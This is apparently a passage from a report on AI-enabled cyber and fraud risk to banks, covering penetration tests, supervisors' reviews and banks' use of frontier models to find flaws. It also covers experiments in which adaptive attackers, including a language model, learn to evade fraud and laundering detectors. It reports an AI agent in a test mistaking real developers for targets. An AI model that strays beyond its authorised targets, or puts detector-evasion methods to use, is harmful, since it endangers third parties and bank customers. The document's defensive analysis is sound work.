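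CBEST also includes a self-assessment of how well a firm collects and uses intelligence about attackers, which an outside specialist reviews. Scores exceeded the firms' targets in all four categories. This is compatible with the less favourable test results, since a firm can know about attackers without being able to stop them. For the same reason, high scores are weak evidence that a firm can stop an attack.

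### The ECB's 2026 review

In November 2026 the ECB published the results of its annual review of the banks it supervises directly. The review found that 92% of the 108 banks covered had deficiencies in cybersecurity, the management of risks from outside suppliers and controls on technology risk, according to Bentzien (2026) in *EZB*. Operational and technology risk were among the categories with the weakest scores. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026), published by Risk.net, also reports the 92% figure and adds that nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores.

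The ECB's 92% figure groups three areas of weakness together, and a deficiency can be anything from incomplete paperwork on a supplier to a serious gap in a bank's defences, so it is not the share of banks that an attacker could break into. The figure comes from a general review of each bank's risks and management, whereas the CBEST findings come from attacks carried out to test banks' defences. The ECB's figure covers far more banks, but CBEST provides much stronger evidence that an intruder could use the weaknesses it found.

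Reuters' *EZB* (2026) reports that the ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks in 2026, and that the number of new measures fell by about half from the previous year. The ECB had just simplified its review to concentrate on the most severe risks, and Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026) links the fall to that change, so the lower number is not good evidence that banks became safer. Only 12% of the new measures concerned operational risk, compared with 33% for credit risk. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, said that weaknesses in operational resilience still needed attention and that banks had to resolve outstanding findings.

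### Basic weaknesses and cheaper attacks

If human testers can already get into a firm, an attacker does not need a frontier model to do so. At the firms in the CBEST sample, AI therefore affects how often and how quickly intrusions can happen more than whether they are possible. Skilled attackers are scarce and have to choose their targets. In AISI's Zero Energy test, by contrast, the median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. At that price, an attacker could try many more firms, including banks that were previously not worth the effort and are too small for DORA's compulsory tests.

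The missing software fixes that CBEST testers found become more dangerous as well, since models in *ExploitGym* turned some known flaws into working attacks.

The findings on monitoring may be the most worrying. The NCSC expects attacks like those in Zero Energy to be detectable, but that helps little if a firm's monitoring misses the early stages of an intrusion. Regulators' CBEST tests found this weakness at some important institutions, and there is no obvious reason to expect better monitoring at smaller ones.

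The record also gives some reason for hope, because firms already know how to install fixes, remove exposed passwords, limit access and separate networks, and each of these makes an attack harder for both people and models. After Zero Energy, though, banks cannot rely on careful configuration alone and also have to improve their detection and response.

It is harder to stop attackers from deceiving staff. In comments published with the CBEST findings, the NCSC warned that AI has made phishing easier and that staff may find malicious messages increasingly hard to recognise. It recommended regular training, but stronger helpdesk checks are probably more dependable because they do not rely on an employee recognising a convincing fake message.

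### Whether testers use AI

The published rules for CBEST and DORA do not require testers to attack with AI. DORA's rules on outside testers concern people, and require a red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The rules do not forbid AI tools, so some teams may already use them.

A test scenario could also feature an AI-enabled attacker. DORA's rules require most scenarios to copy known threats, but they allow one to be forward-looking and even fictional. A firm could base that scenario on a future AI, such as a freely downloadable model with the skills of GPT-6 Astra. The other scenarios could include attacks that criminals already carry out with AI. The 2025 CBEST review lists "AI-driven automation" among the techniques of highly capable attackers, but does not report whether any tester used it.

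There is little sign that the spring alarm over Claude Mythos Preview has changed the formal schemes. In June 2026 CREST, the body that accredits CBEST's testers, published guidance on threat-led tests for financial firms and supervisors. *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services* (Healy, 2026) summarises its main requirements, including at least two scenarios, without mentioning AI. The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include both DORA penetration tests and analysis of AI-driven cyber threats, but Europa Press lists these as separate activities. There is no indication that the ECB will make AI part of the tests.

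Autonomous agents call for caution in live tests because they can pick the wrong targets. During an AISI exercise in July, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for targets. A similar mistake in a live test could take an agent into the systems of a supplier or another bank, which DORA's rules forbid unless those systems are in scope. Having a human tester approve each step on live systems would be safer, but it would remove much of the speed that makes AI attackers different.

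A test without AI can mislead a bank about how quickly its defenders need to react. A human red team may spread its work over 12 weeks, whereas the fastest run in Zero Energy took just over five hours. A security team that finds the human testers after several days has done well by the standards of the test, but would have been too late to stop an attack as fast as that run. The test may also make an AI attack seem harder to detect than it would be, since an agent that works quickly may set off more alarms than a careful person.

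### Testing recovery instead of entry

The Bank of England's resilience stress test, planned for 2027, assumes that a severe disruption has already happened, whereas an attack test examines whether testers can get into one firm and whether its staff notice. In a resilience stress test, firms work out how they would keep essential services running, how long recovery would take and what harm customers and other firms would suffer in the meantime. This doesn't require anyone to attack a live system.

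This makes a stress test suitable for events too dangerous to cause, such as the loss of a payment service that many banks depend on. It can also examine several firms together, which matters if attackers use the same software flaw against all of them. But because the scenario assumes that the disruption occurs, the test provides no evidence of how likely an AI-driven attack is to succeed. Its results also depend partly on firms' own estimates of how they would cope, which may be optimistic.

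### Few tests, far apart

Threat-led penetration tests come closer to a real attack on a bank than any other method available to supervisors, because they involve the bank's actual systems, staff and mistakes, which no simulated network can reproduce. This realism makes the tests slow and expensive, so few are run.

Thirteen assessments a year are too few for precise industry-wide estimates. If all 13 firms had shared one weakness (the Bank reported no such finding), the Wilson interval for the share of all firms with that weakness would still run from 77% to 100%. Even that range would require a random sample, and regulators choose firms for CBEST by importance and by their own priorities. DORA should eventually produce more results. If the ECB tested all 108 of its banks once every three years, about 36 would face a test each year.

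AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 200-fold in the three years between one DORA test and the next. The trend may not last that long, but even much slower growth would make an old result a poor guide to current risk. A bank's own systems also change between tests. A commentator quoted by Professional Security called CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and argued that firms should use them to supplement continuous automated testing of their own controls.

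The result also depends on who runs the test. A bank may do well because its defences are strong, or because its testers were unimaginative or short of time. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments so that the firms face a wider range of methods.

There is a strong case for keeping detailed reports on a bank's weaknesses secret, because they would help criminals. But secrecy also prevents customers and researchers from comparing banks or finding out whether a bank has fixed the problems testers found. American Banker cites it as one reason it is hard to tell whether UK or US banks are better defended. The Bank of England publishes anonymous findings each year, as in its *2024 CBEST Thematic*, but the firms it tests can change from year to year. A change in the reported weaknesses may therefore reflect a different group of firms, and does not show whether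 any of them improved.

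## Banks' own searches with frontier models

A bank undergoes a threat-led penetration test once every few years at most, but it can search its own code for weaknesses at any time. Since April 2026, some banks have used frontier models for this. These searches are the most direct evidence of what such a model finds inside a bank, but the banks keep nearly all the results private.

### Who had access to Mythos

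JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic named as a member of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Bank of America had also taken part from the start, according to a source cited in CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. Within a week of the announcement, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model. Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that US officials had urged the banks to run it against their own systems, without naming a specific threat.

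Euro-area banks had no such access, because Anthropic admitted only a limited number of organisations, most of them American. On 21 April people familiar with its plans expected European banks to join within days or weeks, after security checks, but The Irish Times reported that Anthropic was still turning them away in May. The ECB, which supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of several Wall Street banks, called a meeting and urged those lenders to share what they had learned. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, told the other banks that their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction".

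In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* says they reportedly included Swift, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades. But the US government had begun to restrict who could use Mythos. Anthropic said at the end of June that it had permission to supply trusted US organisations, and it began admitting foreign ones to the newer Mythos 5 in July, according to Euronext. At that point only a handful of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local operations of US lenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, after long negotiations.

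The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank, was helping the French AI developer Mistral build a comparable model. Banks without Mythos could also use models on general sale. Anthropic said that many of these could already find large numbers of flaws but missed the most sophisticated ones. Exclusion from the programme probably kept European banks from finding some of the most sophisticated flaws, but they could still start searching.

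### What firms told the FCA

In September 2026 the FCA published a review of how financial firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier models with hacking skills. Its staff spoke to firms and summarised what they heard under five themes:

- Models find flaws faster than firms can deal with them.
- Using a model tests the whole organisation, including whether each risk has an owner and whether there are enough engineers to make repairs.
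- The value of a model depends more on the harness than on which model a firm chooses.
- Basic security matters more than before. The models exposed weak access controls and incomplete records of which systems depend on which.
- People still have to check findings, set priorities and decide which risks to accept.

Some firms began with a small, targeted search to find bottlenecks in their repair process before they scaled up. Several described the experience as a stress test. Even after experts rejected a substantial proportion of a model's findings, the genuine ones could put heavy pressure on repair teams.

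The FCA published no count of firms, flaws or repair times, and reported no independent check of the firms' accounts. The review is therefore good evidence of which problems firms meet, but not of how common each one is. Firms also had some reason to present themselves well, since it is easier to tell a regulator that engineers are busy than that a serious flaw has gone unfixed for years. The FCA wrote the review mainly to help small and medium-sized firms and introduced no new rules, although the law firm Linklaters reads it as a preview of questions that supervisors are likely to ask.

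### Building the harness

On the same day, the Bank of England published a companion article on harnesses. The article drew on a forum the Bank had launched in July, where the largest UK-headquartered banks and market operators share experience with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC (Bank of England, *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, 2026).

In one harness that the Bank of England describes, several agents each look for a different type of flaw, then cross-check one another's findings before a person sees them. Some firms add a layer of software that can send the search to one model and the checking to another, which lets them replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. Ready-made harnesses from AI vendors are easier to adopt, but firms may not be able to see how these harnesses reach their results or adapt the harnesses to their own systems.

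The model works better when firms give it source code, lists of machines, network plans and details of existing controls. The same material would be extremely useful to an intruder who took over the harness, so firms consider keeping some code and higher-risk business areas out of the model's reach.

Firms also have to decide where to run the model. Participants generally considered it riskier to run one in a live network, particularly with its cyber safeguards removed, so firms are trying isolated copies of their systems. This protects customers but makes the test less realistic, because a copy may have different settings and usually has nobody watching for intruders.

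These choices affect the results. Two banks that run the same model over similar code may report very different numbers of flaws because one gave the model more context or checked its output more strictly. Differences in raw counts would then reflect the harnesses as much as the banks' security.

### How small flaws combine

Vulnerability chaining means using several flaws together to achieve something that none of them allows alone. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of internal accounts, another let an ordinary user read a settings file, and a third give a maintenance account more access than it needs. Each might be rated low in severity, but together they could let an intruder get from an ordinary login to a payment system.

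Skilled human attackers have always linked flaws into chains, but doing so takes time and broad knowledge of different systems. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had attacked web browsers by linking several flaws. In one test, Anthropic's security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and took part in Glasswing, found the model especially good at turning separate flaws into complete attacks, according to The Next Web.

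This undermines the usual way of organising repairs. Teams commonly rate each flaw from low to critical, fix the critical ones first and may leave the low ones for months. But a single flaw's rating is a poor guide to what it does in combination with others. A bank with 1,000 low-rated flaws has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless to an attacker, but no human team could examine them all. A model that understands how the systems connect can look for the few that matter.

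Firms told the FCA that they increasingly rank repairs by the damage a whole attack path could do. They also consider how easily an attacker could use each flaw, what access the attacker would need first, which other controls stand in the way and which business services depend on the system. An attack that chains several flaws together fails if any essential step is blocked, so a bank can sometimes block several attack paths by fixing one modest flaw that they share.

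### From candidate to closed fix

A model's first output is only a claim that a flaw exists. Someone has to reproduce the flaw to confirm that it is real, and judge whether an attacker could use it. The owner of the software then designs a fix and tests that it does not break anything else. At a bank, managers also have to approve the change before staff install it on every affected machine. The bank closes the finding only when it has evidence that the weakness is gone.

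No bank has published counts for these stages. The fullest public figures come from Anthropic's scans of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The people who look after it, called maintainers, are often volunteers. The figures do not measure weaknesses in banks' own systems, although banks also use open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

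| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Checking the candidates causes the first delay. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes at their request, and these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. This speeds up reporting but leaves maintainers to find the mistakes themselves.

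Repair is even slower. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Reports arrived much faster than patches, so the number of reported flaws not known to be patched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

A patch then has to reach the people who use the software. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if no bank has installed it. The time before installation is dangerous because attackers can study the fix to work out what was wrong. Elderson said this might now take 30 minutes instead of weeks. But banks cannot install everything at once, because a rushed change can bring down a payment service. Bailey warned the Treasury Committee that faster patching could create operational risks if testing and recovery did not keep pace.

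Companies that repair their own code can move faster than volunteers. Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. It did not say how many flaws they had found, so the share fixed is unknown. A bank can likewise move faster on code it wrote itself, but it must wait for the supplier to fix purchased software. According to the Bank of England article, some suppliers have fewer engineers than the firms that depend on them.

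### The dispute over the numbers

Critics consider Anthropic's record much worse than the table suggests. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public register of individual findings. It also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

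The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates, but most candidates had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the critique with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that it is partly right and partly based on a misreading of the figures. Anthropic counts 629 patches, nearly three times as many. It publishes the details of a finding in the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain some of the gap. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Even so, 629 patches from 5,087 reports is a low rate, and VulnCheck's main complaint, that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed, matches Anthropic's own account.

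The accuracy of the findings is harder to establish. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, so it overstates how many findings lead to useful repairs. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Results from one project cannot overturn a rate based on thousands of findings, but they show how much work unchecked reports can create for maintainers.

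Claude also tended to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. A bank that repaired flaws in the order a model suggested could therefore waste effort on harmless ones while leaving unrepaired several low-rated flaws that are dangerous in combination.

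### What a bank's own search can prove

When a bank's engineers reproduce a flaw that a model found, they have good evidence that the weakness exists. If confirmed flaws pile up, the bank also learns that its bottleneck is repairing flaws rather than finding them. Neither conclusion requires a realistic attack, so a bank's own trials are useful even in an isolated copy of its network.

The results of a bank's own search are much weaker evidence about whether an outsider could use a flaw than about whether the flaw exists. The bank may have given the model source code and network plans that a criminal would have to steal. The model may also have started inside the network with nobody trying to expel it, as in AISI's spring ranges. A serious flaw in a program that only three administrators can reach may matter less than a modest one on the public website. To find out whether an outsider could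 use the flaw, the bank would need something like a threat-led penetration test.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed flaws. A bank can roughly estimate how many by comparing two separate searches. If one finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear in both, the standard estimate is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100 flaws in total. The searches found 80 different flaws between them, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. This assumes that the searches are independent. Two runs of the same model probably overlook the same kinds of flaw, so the true number would be higher, and using a different model for the second search would give a better estimate.

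### What banks choose to disclose

Banks decide which of their results become public. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley either declined to comment on their first tests of Mythos or did not immediately respond. In May, UBS and Standard Chartered also declined to discuss the model, and Deutsche Bank would not comment on individual suppliers or models, according to S&P Global. Banks have good reason to stay silent while a flaw is unfixed, but they also have little incentive to publish the details once it is fixed.

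Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. It did not name the bank or specify the model's exact role, and one success does not show how many frauds the model missed. Supervisors have more information than the public, and Bailey said the Bank of England had drawn on confidential discussions with regulated firms in judging the threat.

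## Experiments on fraud filters and transaction checks

A fraud filter can work exactly as designed and still approve a fraudulent payment that looks ordinary, so a fraudster does not need the coding mistakes that banks look for when they search their own software with frontier models. Researchers study this weakness by letting a simulated fraudster adapt to a filter and measuring how many more fraudulent payments get through. Nearly all of these experiments run offline on old or artificial payments, so nobody loses money, but the results may not hold for a real bank.

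### How a filter scores a payment

Most filters combine rules with a machine-learned score. Staff write the rules, such as one that holds any large payment to a country the customer has never paid before. The score comes from a model trained on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. The bank chooses a threshold and flags every payment that scores above it.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical filter for card payments. A payment goes through only if a set of rules and a model both accept it, and investigators see only the few payments that look most suspicious. The model uses details of the payment, such as the amount and the merchant's country, and summaries of how the card and the payment terminal have been used before. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount but usually cannot see or change that history.

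### How money-laundering checks differ

A fraud filter checks for dishonest payments, while money-laundering monitoring checks whether the money moving through an account looks like the proceeds of crime. Each transfer may look normal, and the suspicious pattern may appear only across several accounts and weeks, as when many accounts send money to one. An alert normally goes to an investigator, who may report the customer to the national financial intelligence unit.

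Banks are also more likely to learn about missed fraud than missed money laundering, because fraud victims often complain. Nobody complains about a successful laundering scheme, so the bank may never find out.

Instant payments leave less time for either check. EU law requires banks to complete instant euro transfers within ten seconds at any hour. Abolfadl (2026) explains in *KONTOGRAPH* that this removes the overnight window in which banks used to run their laundering analysis. Abolfadl's prototype scored 99% of simulated payments within 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so speed alone does not rule out checking every payment. That figure is for a simple model, though, and Abolfadl did not time a more accurate one that tracks relationships between accounts.

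### Why most alerts are false

A filter's detection rate and false-positive rate do not by themselves show how many of its alerts are real. That share is its precision, and it also depends on how common fraud is. If *d* is the detection rate (which researchers call recall), *r* the false-positive rate and *f* the share of all payments that are fraudulent, then:

precision = *df* / (*df* + *r*(1 − *f*))

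If 1,000 of a bank's 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, a filter with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate catches 800 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate payments, so only 7.4% of its 10,790 alerts are for fraudulent payments.

Now suppose that fraudsters adapt and the detection rate falls to 50%. The bank can accept the extra losses or lower its threshold. If it can get back to 80% only by accepting a 3% false-positive rate, the results are:

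| | Before fraudsters adapt | After, same threshold | After, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| False alerts | 9,990 | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6% |

The lower threshold catches 300 more frauds but raises 19,980 more false alerts, or about 67 for each extra fraud caught. Each false alert delays an honest customer or takes up an investigator's time. An adaptive attacker can therefore harm a bank even when the bank restores its detection rate, and an experiment that reports detection without false positives leaves out this harm.

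Accuracy, the share of all payments that a filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure for the same reason. A filter that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate in this example.

### Attackers who can see the filter

The simplest experiments give the attacker full knowledge of the fraud filter. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 284,807 real card payments that European cardholders made over two days in 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. Its filter was a logistic regression, a basic statistical model that turns a weighted sum of a payment's details into a probability of fraud.

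The filter detected 92% of ordinary frauds, but 56% after the researchers altered the frauds to mislead it. The test set held only about 98 frauds, so the filter caught about 90 before the changes and about 55 after. Accuracy was 99% both times, and precision fell from 17% to 11%.

This is probably close to a worst case for that filter. The attacker could read the model's internal workings, which a bank keeps secret. The publishers of the data had replaced all but two of the details of each payment with anonymous mathematical combinations to protect customers. The experiment also changed those combinations directly, which no cardholder can do, so some of the altered frauds may not correspond to any payment a person could make.

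In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested how much such assumptions matter by running the same attack on the same model under different limits. At first, the attacker could change anything. Then every altered record had to be valid, so a card could not, for example, be part Visa and part Mastercard. Finally, the attacker could change only details that a real fraudster might control, not the institution's own records.

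The researchers measured the damage with average precision, which summarises a filter's precision across all possible thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of payments that are fraudulent. For a neural network that screened online purchases, the score fell from 0.43 to 0.08 when the attacker could change anything, but only to 0.41 when the attacker could change only realistic details. Limiting what the attacker controlled also cut the average number of valid records that changed the model's decision from 94 to 4.

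The same limit did not protect a model that predicted loan defaults. The attack changed the model's decision on 2,832 valid records, about one in ten of those tested, because applicants supply much of the information the model relies on. If the researchers had run the attack without the limit and discarded invalid records afterwards, they would have counted about four successes and might have called the model safe. A bank reading such a study therefore needs to know what the attacker could change as well as how far the score fell.

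Zeng and colleagues also tried some defences. Training a model on altered records raised the loan model's score under attack from 0.11 to 0.32, slightly above its score of 0.31 before any attack. It brought smaller gains on online purchases and simulated card payments. Trimming extreme values before the model saw them did not help and sometimes made things worse. These results come from three runs of each experiment, and the researchers limited the attacker by a mathematical measure of change and not by what the changes would cost a criminal. (The name is also that of an unrelated benchmark, Pai and Xian's *FraudBench* (2026), which tests banks' AI agents and not their filters.)

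### Attackers who learn from refusals

A thief outside the bank cannot see its fraud-detection model, but can see whether a payment goes through. Lunghi and colleagues built an attacker that starts with no data and learns only from those results, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The attacker is a small specialised program, not a language model.

The researchers compared it with a simpler attacker that imitates genuine payments, and gave this imitator an advantage by supplying real examples to copy. Both faced a filter that combined a rule against extreme values with either a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) or a neural network. The table gives the share of simulated payments that got through when the attacker could not control the history of the card or the terminal.

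| Filter | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The two models detected ordinary frauds at almost the same rate, 82% and 81%. A bank that chose between them by those rates could have picked the one that an adaptive attacker defeats almost every time. The random forest resisted the attacker well in this setting because the attacker learned almost nothing from its replies.

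The random forest did worse when the attacker controlled every detail of the payment. The attacker's success rate then rose from 15% over the first 300 attempts to 75% over the first 4,000. The random forest was also weaker on the 2013 card data, where an attacker who controlled only a quarter of the details got 64% of 4,000 payments through. The researchers had to choose those details at random because the data are anonymous, so the result gives little indication of which ones a thief could control.

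The detection figures also need adjusting, because the researchers balanced their data between fraudulent and genuine payments. On that mix, 95% of the random forest's alerts were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 4%. If only one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, as in the earlier example, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. A bank would probably choose a less strict setting, which would let more fraud through even before anyone adapted to the filter.

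This experiment is relevant to frontier AI mainly because it needed so little AI. A small program with no knowledge of banking learned to defeat one of the filters within a few hundred attempts. A frontier model might learn faster, or write such a program itself, but the experiment did not test that.

### Language models as simulated launderers

*TransXion* comes closer to testing an AI agent. In it, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to change simulated laundering schemes to try to make them harder to detect. They measured the average precision of two detectors on three versions of AMLWorld, a public set of artificial transactions that other researchers had built. The first version was the original, the second had schemes the language model had changed without any feedback, and the third had schemes it had changed after being trained on a detector's scores.

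| Version of the data | Detector that analyses networks of accounts | Detector that uses decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Language model without feedback | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Language model trained on a detector's scores | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Without feedback, the language model made laundering harder for one detector to find and slightly easier for the other, but with feedback it made laundering harder for both to find. The gains also carried over between types of detector. When the language model trained against a decision-tree detector, the network detector's score fell to 0.43, lower than in any version in the table. A criminal who could practise against one system might therefore gain some advantage against another.

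These results are not evidence about frontier models, because the researchers adapted a language model with their own training and used artificial launderers, customers and payments. A criminal would also need a detector to practise against, and banks do not disclose their detectors' scores.

Most other laundering simulators do not model criminals who learn. *AMLgentex* (2025) allows some adjustment of the criminals' behaviour but does not model them learning from detection and changing their methods. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested 16 language models as fraudsters and found that more capable models generally succeeded more often. The models' targets were simulated people on social platforms, so the test was closer to deceiving customers than to getting past a filter.

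### Project Hertha

The largest public experiment on the defending side is Project Hertha, by the Bank of England and the London centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. It tested whether the operator of a payment system could help banks find accounts involved in financial crime. Each bank sees little beyond its own customers' activity. The operator sees transfers between all the banks, though it knows much less about each account.

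The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* created artificial data on 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions over one year, using models trained on anonymised bank records. The team spread the customers across eight fictional banks and added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, which experts helped design. About 1% of the accounts were illicit.

The detectors trained on seven types of scheme from the first nine months, then searched data from the last three months. The other three types were missing from the training data, so they represented new criminal methods. In every case the detector flagged 1% of accounts, which made the comparison fair.

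| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The Paypers' *BIS and BoE test AI to spot financial crime in retail payments* (2025) reported that the experiments helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts. The share found rose from 44% to 49%, so even the improved system missed about half. For new types of financial crime, the relative gain was 26%. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement material but small.

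The extra information helped most with complicated schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks. It helped much less when criminals used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. Banks also had to learn from past investigations when to trust the payment system's scores. They did worse relying on the scores alone than using their own monitoring.

The payment system's model found 31% of the accounts in new types of scheme after training on confirmed cases of past crime. A model that only looked for unusual activity found 5%, and at least 92% of its alerts were false.

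The BIS report sometimes uses "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 100% minus precision. Its payment system could find 51% of illicit accounts at a "false positive rate" of 73%, so 27% of its alerts were correct. The report also cites reports that up to 95% of alerts at many banks are false, slightly more than the 92.6% in the example of 1,000,000 payments.

Hertha is good evidence that sharing information across banks can improve detection, but it is weak evidence about AI attackers. The new schemes were unfamiliar to the detector, but nobody had designed them to defeat it, and the simulated criminals did not change their methods when it caught them. A frontier model that plans a scheme to evade the detector would be a harder test.

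### What offline data leave out

A detector's score can vary widely between artificial datasets. In *TransXion*, the same decision-tree model had an average precision of 0.92 on one public laundering dataset, 0.38 on AMLWorld and 0.17 on the researchers' new dataset. A high score may therefore mean only that the artificial crimes are easy to recognise. *AMLNet* (2025) notes that the lack of public datasets of real laundering makes it hard to compare systems.

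A live bank also finds out late which payments were criminal, and often never finds out. Abolfadl simulated this problem with 1,562,860 payments, 2,995 of them criminal. A criminal payment received a confirmed label only if an older rule-based system flagged it and an investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received one, and schemes designed to evade detection were labelled about half as often as ordinary ones.

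These gaps can make a filter look much better than it is. In Abolfadl's final test, the basic model caught 40 of the 44 confirmed cases, or 91%. Suppose a bank had 1,000 criminal payments and confirmed 145 of them. A filter that caught 91% of the confirmed payments would find 132, but the bank would not know how many of the other 855 it had caught, so the filter's true detection rate could be anywhere from 13% to 99%. If a frontier model made fraud harder to notice, the bank might confirm fewer cases, and the filter's measured detection rate could stay high while the bank's losses grew.

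*SR-Fraud* (2026) observes that the patterns a filter learned from old data quickly become outdated as fraudsters adapt. Lunghi and colleagues point out that banks update their models too, so a method that works today may fail after the next update, although updates may come too slowly to stop a fast attack. An experiment that leaves the filter unchanged for 4,000 attempts does not account for these updates.

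Fraudsters do not normally know a bank's rules, thresholds or model, so the results of Fok and colleagues are less relevant to an outsider. The results become much more relevant if an intruder steals the model from inside the bank's network, because the thief could then practise against it offline as often as necessary. Secrecy protects the filter but also keeps independent researchers from testing it. *AMLgentex* cites this opacity as a reason why outsiders cannot reproduce or compare banks' detection systems.

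Card blocking may be the biggest difference between a simulation and a real bank. In the filter that Lunghi and colleagues describe, a refused payment can also lead to the card being blocked. At a 24% success rate, 300 attempts would produce 72 successful payments and 228 refusals, with up to 228 cards blocked. The thief would need a large supply of stolen cards to find out what works. Against the neural network, where the success rate was 80%, the same number of attempts would produce only 60 refusals. A test that lets the attacker retry without losing cards measures how weak the model is, but not whether fraud against it would be profitable.

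Blocks do less to stop a launderer who controls many accounts and can keep operating after losing some, or a fraudster who has persuaded the real customer to make the payment. A payment made by the real customer comes with their genuine history and device, which a thief could not otherwise imitate, so checking those details offers less protection.

### No published test on a working filter

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a frontier model against a bank's working fraud filter. The experiments with adaptive attackers use public or artificial data and filters the researchers built themselves. *SR-Fraud* uses data from a firm's live payment stream, but its language models help to detect fraud. One model call reviews each selected transaction, and a separate agent studies past errors offline once the outcomes are known. A conventional program checks any new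 rule the agent proposes against historical cases before the system adopts it.

Banks may have run private tests of this kind. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell how much a frontier model would lower a real filter's detection rate, or whether it would do better than the small learning program in *FRAUD-RLA*.

A bank could test whether a frontier model can get past its fraud filter without risking customers' money. It could run an isolated copy of the filter on recent payments with known outcomes and let the model act as the fraudster. The model would control only what a thief could control, have a limited number of accounts and lose each one after a blocked payment. The bank could then give a human red team and a simple learning program the same number of accounts to show how much the frontier model adds. Reporting the money obtained and the filter's false-positive rate at the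 same threshold would be more useful than reporting an attack success rate alone.

The bank would also have to check that the copy behaves like the original. Abolfadl converted a trained filter to another software format and found that its scores changed by less than one part in ten million on average. Alerts still rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232, because many payments had scores very close to the threshold. The bank could find such a difference before the test began by comparing the two versions' decisions on the same payments, not just their average scores.

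## Tests of identity checks and human approval

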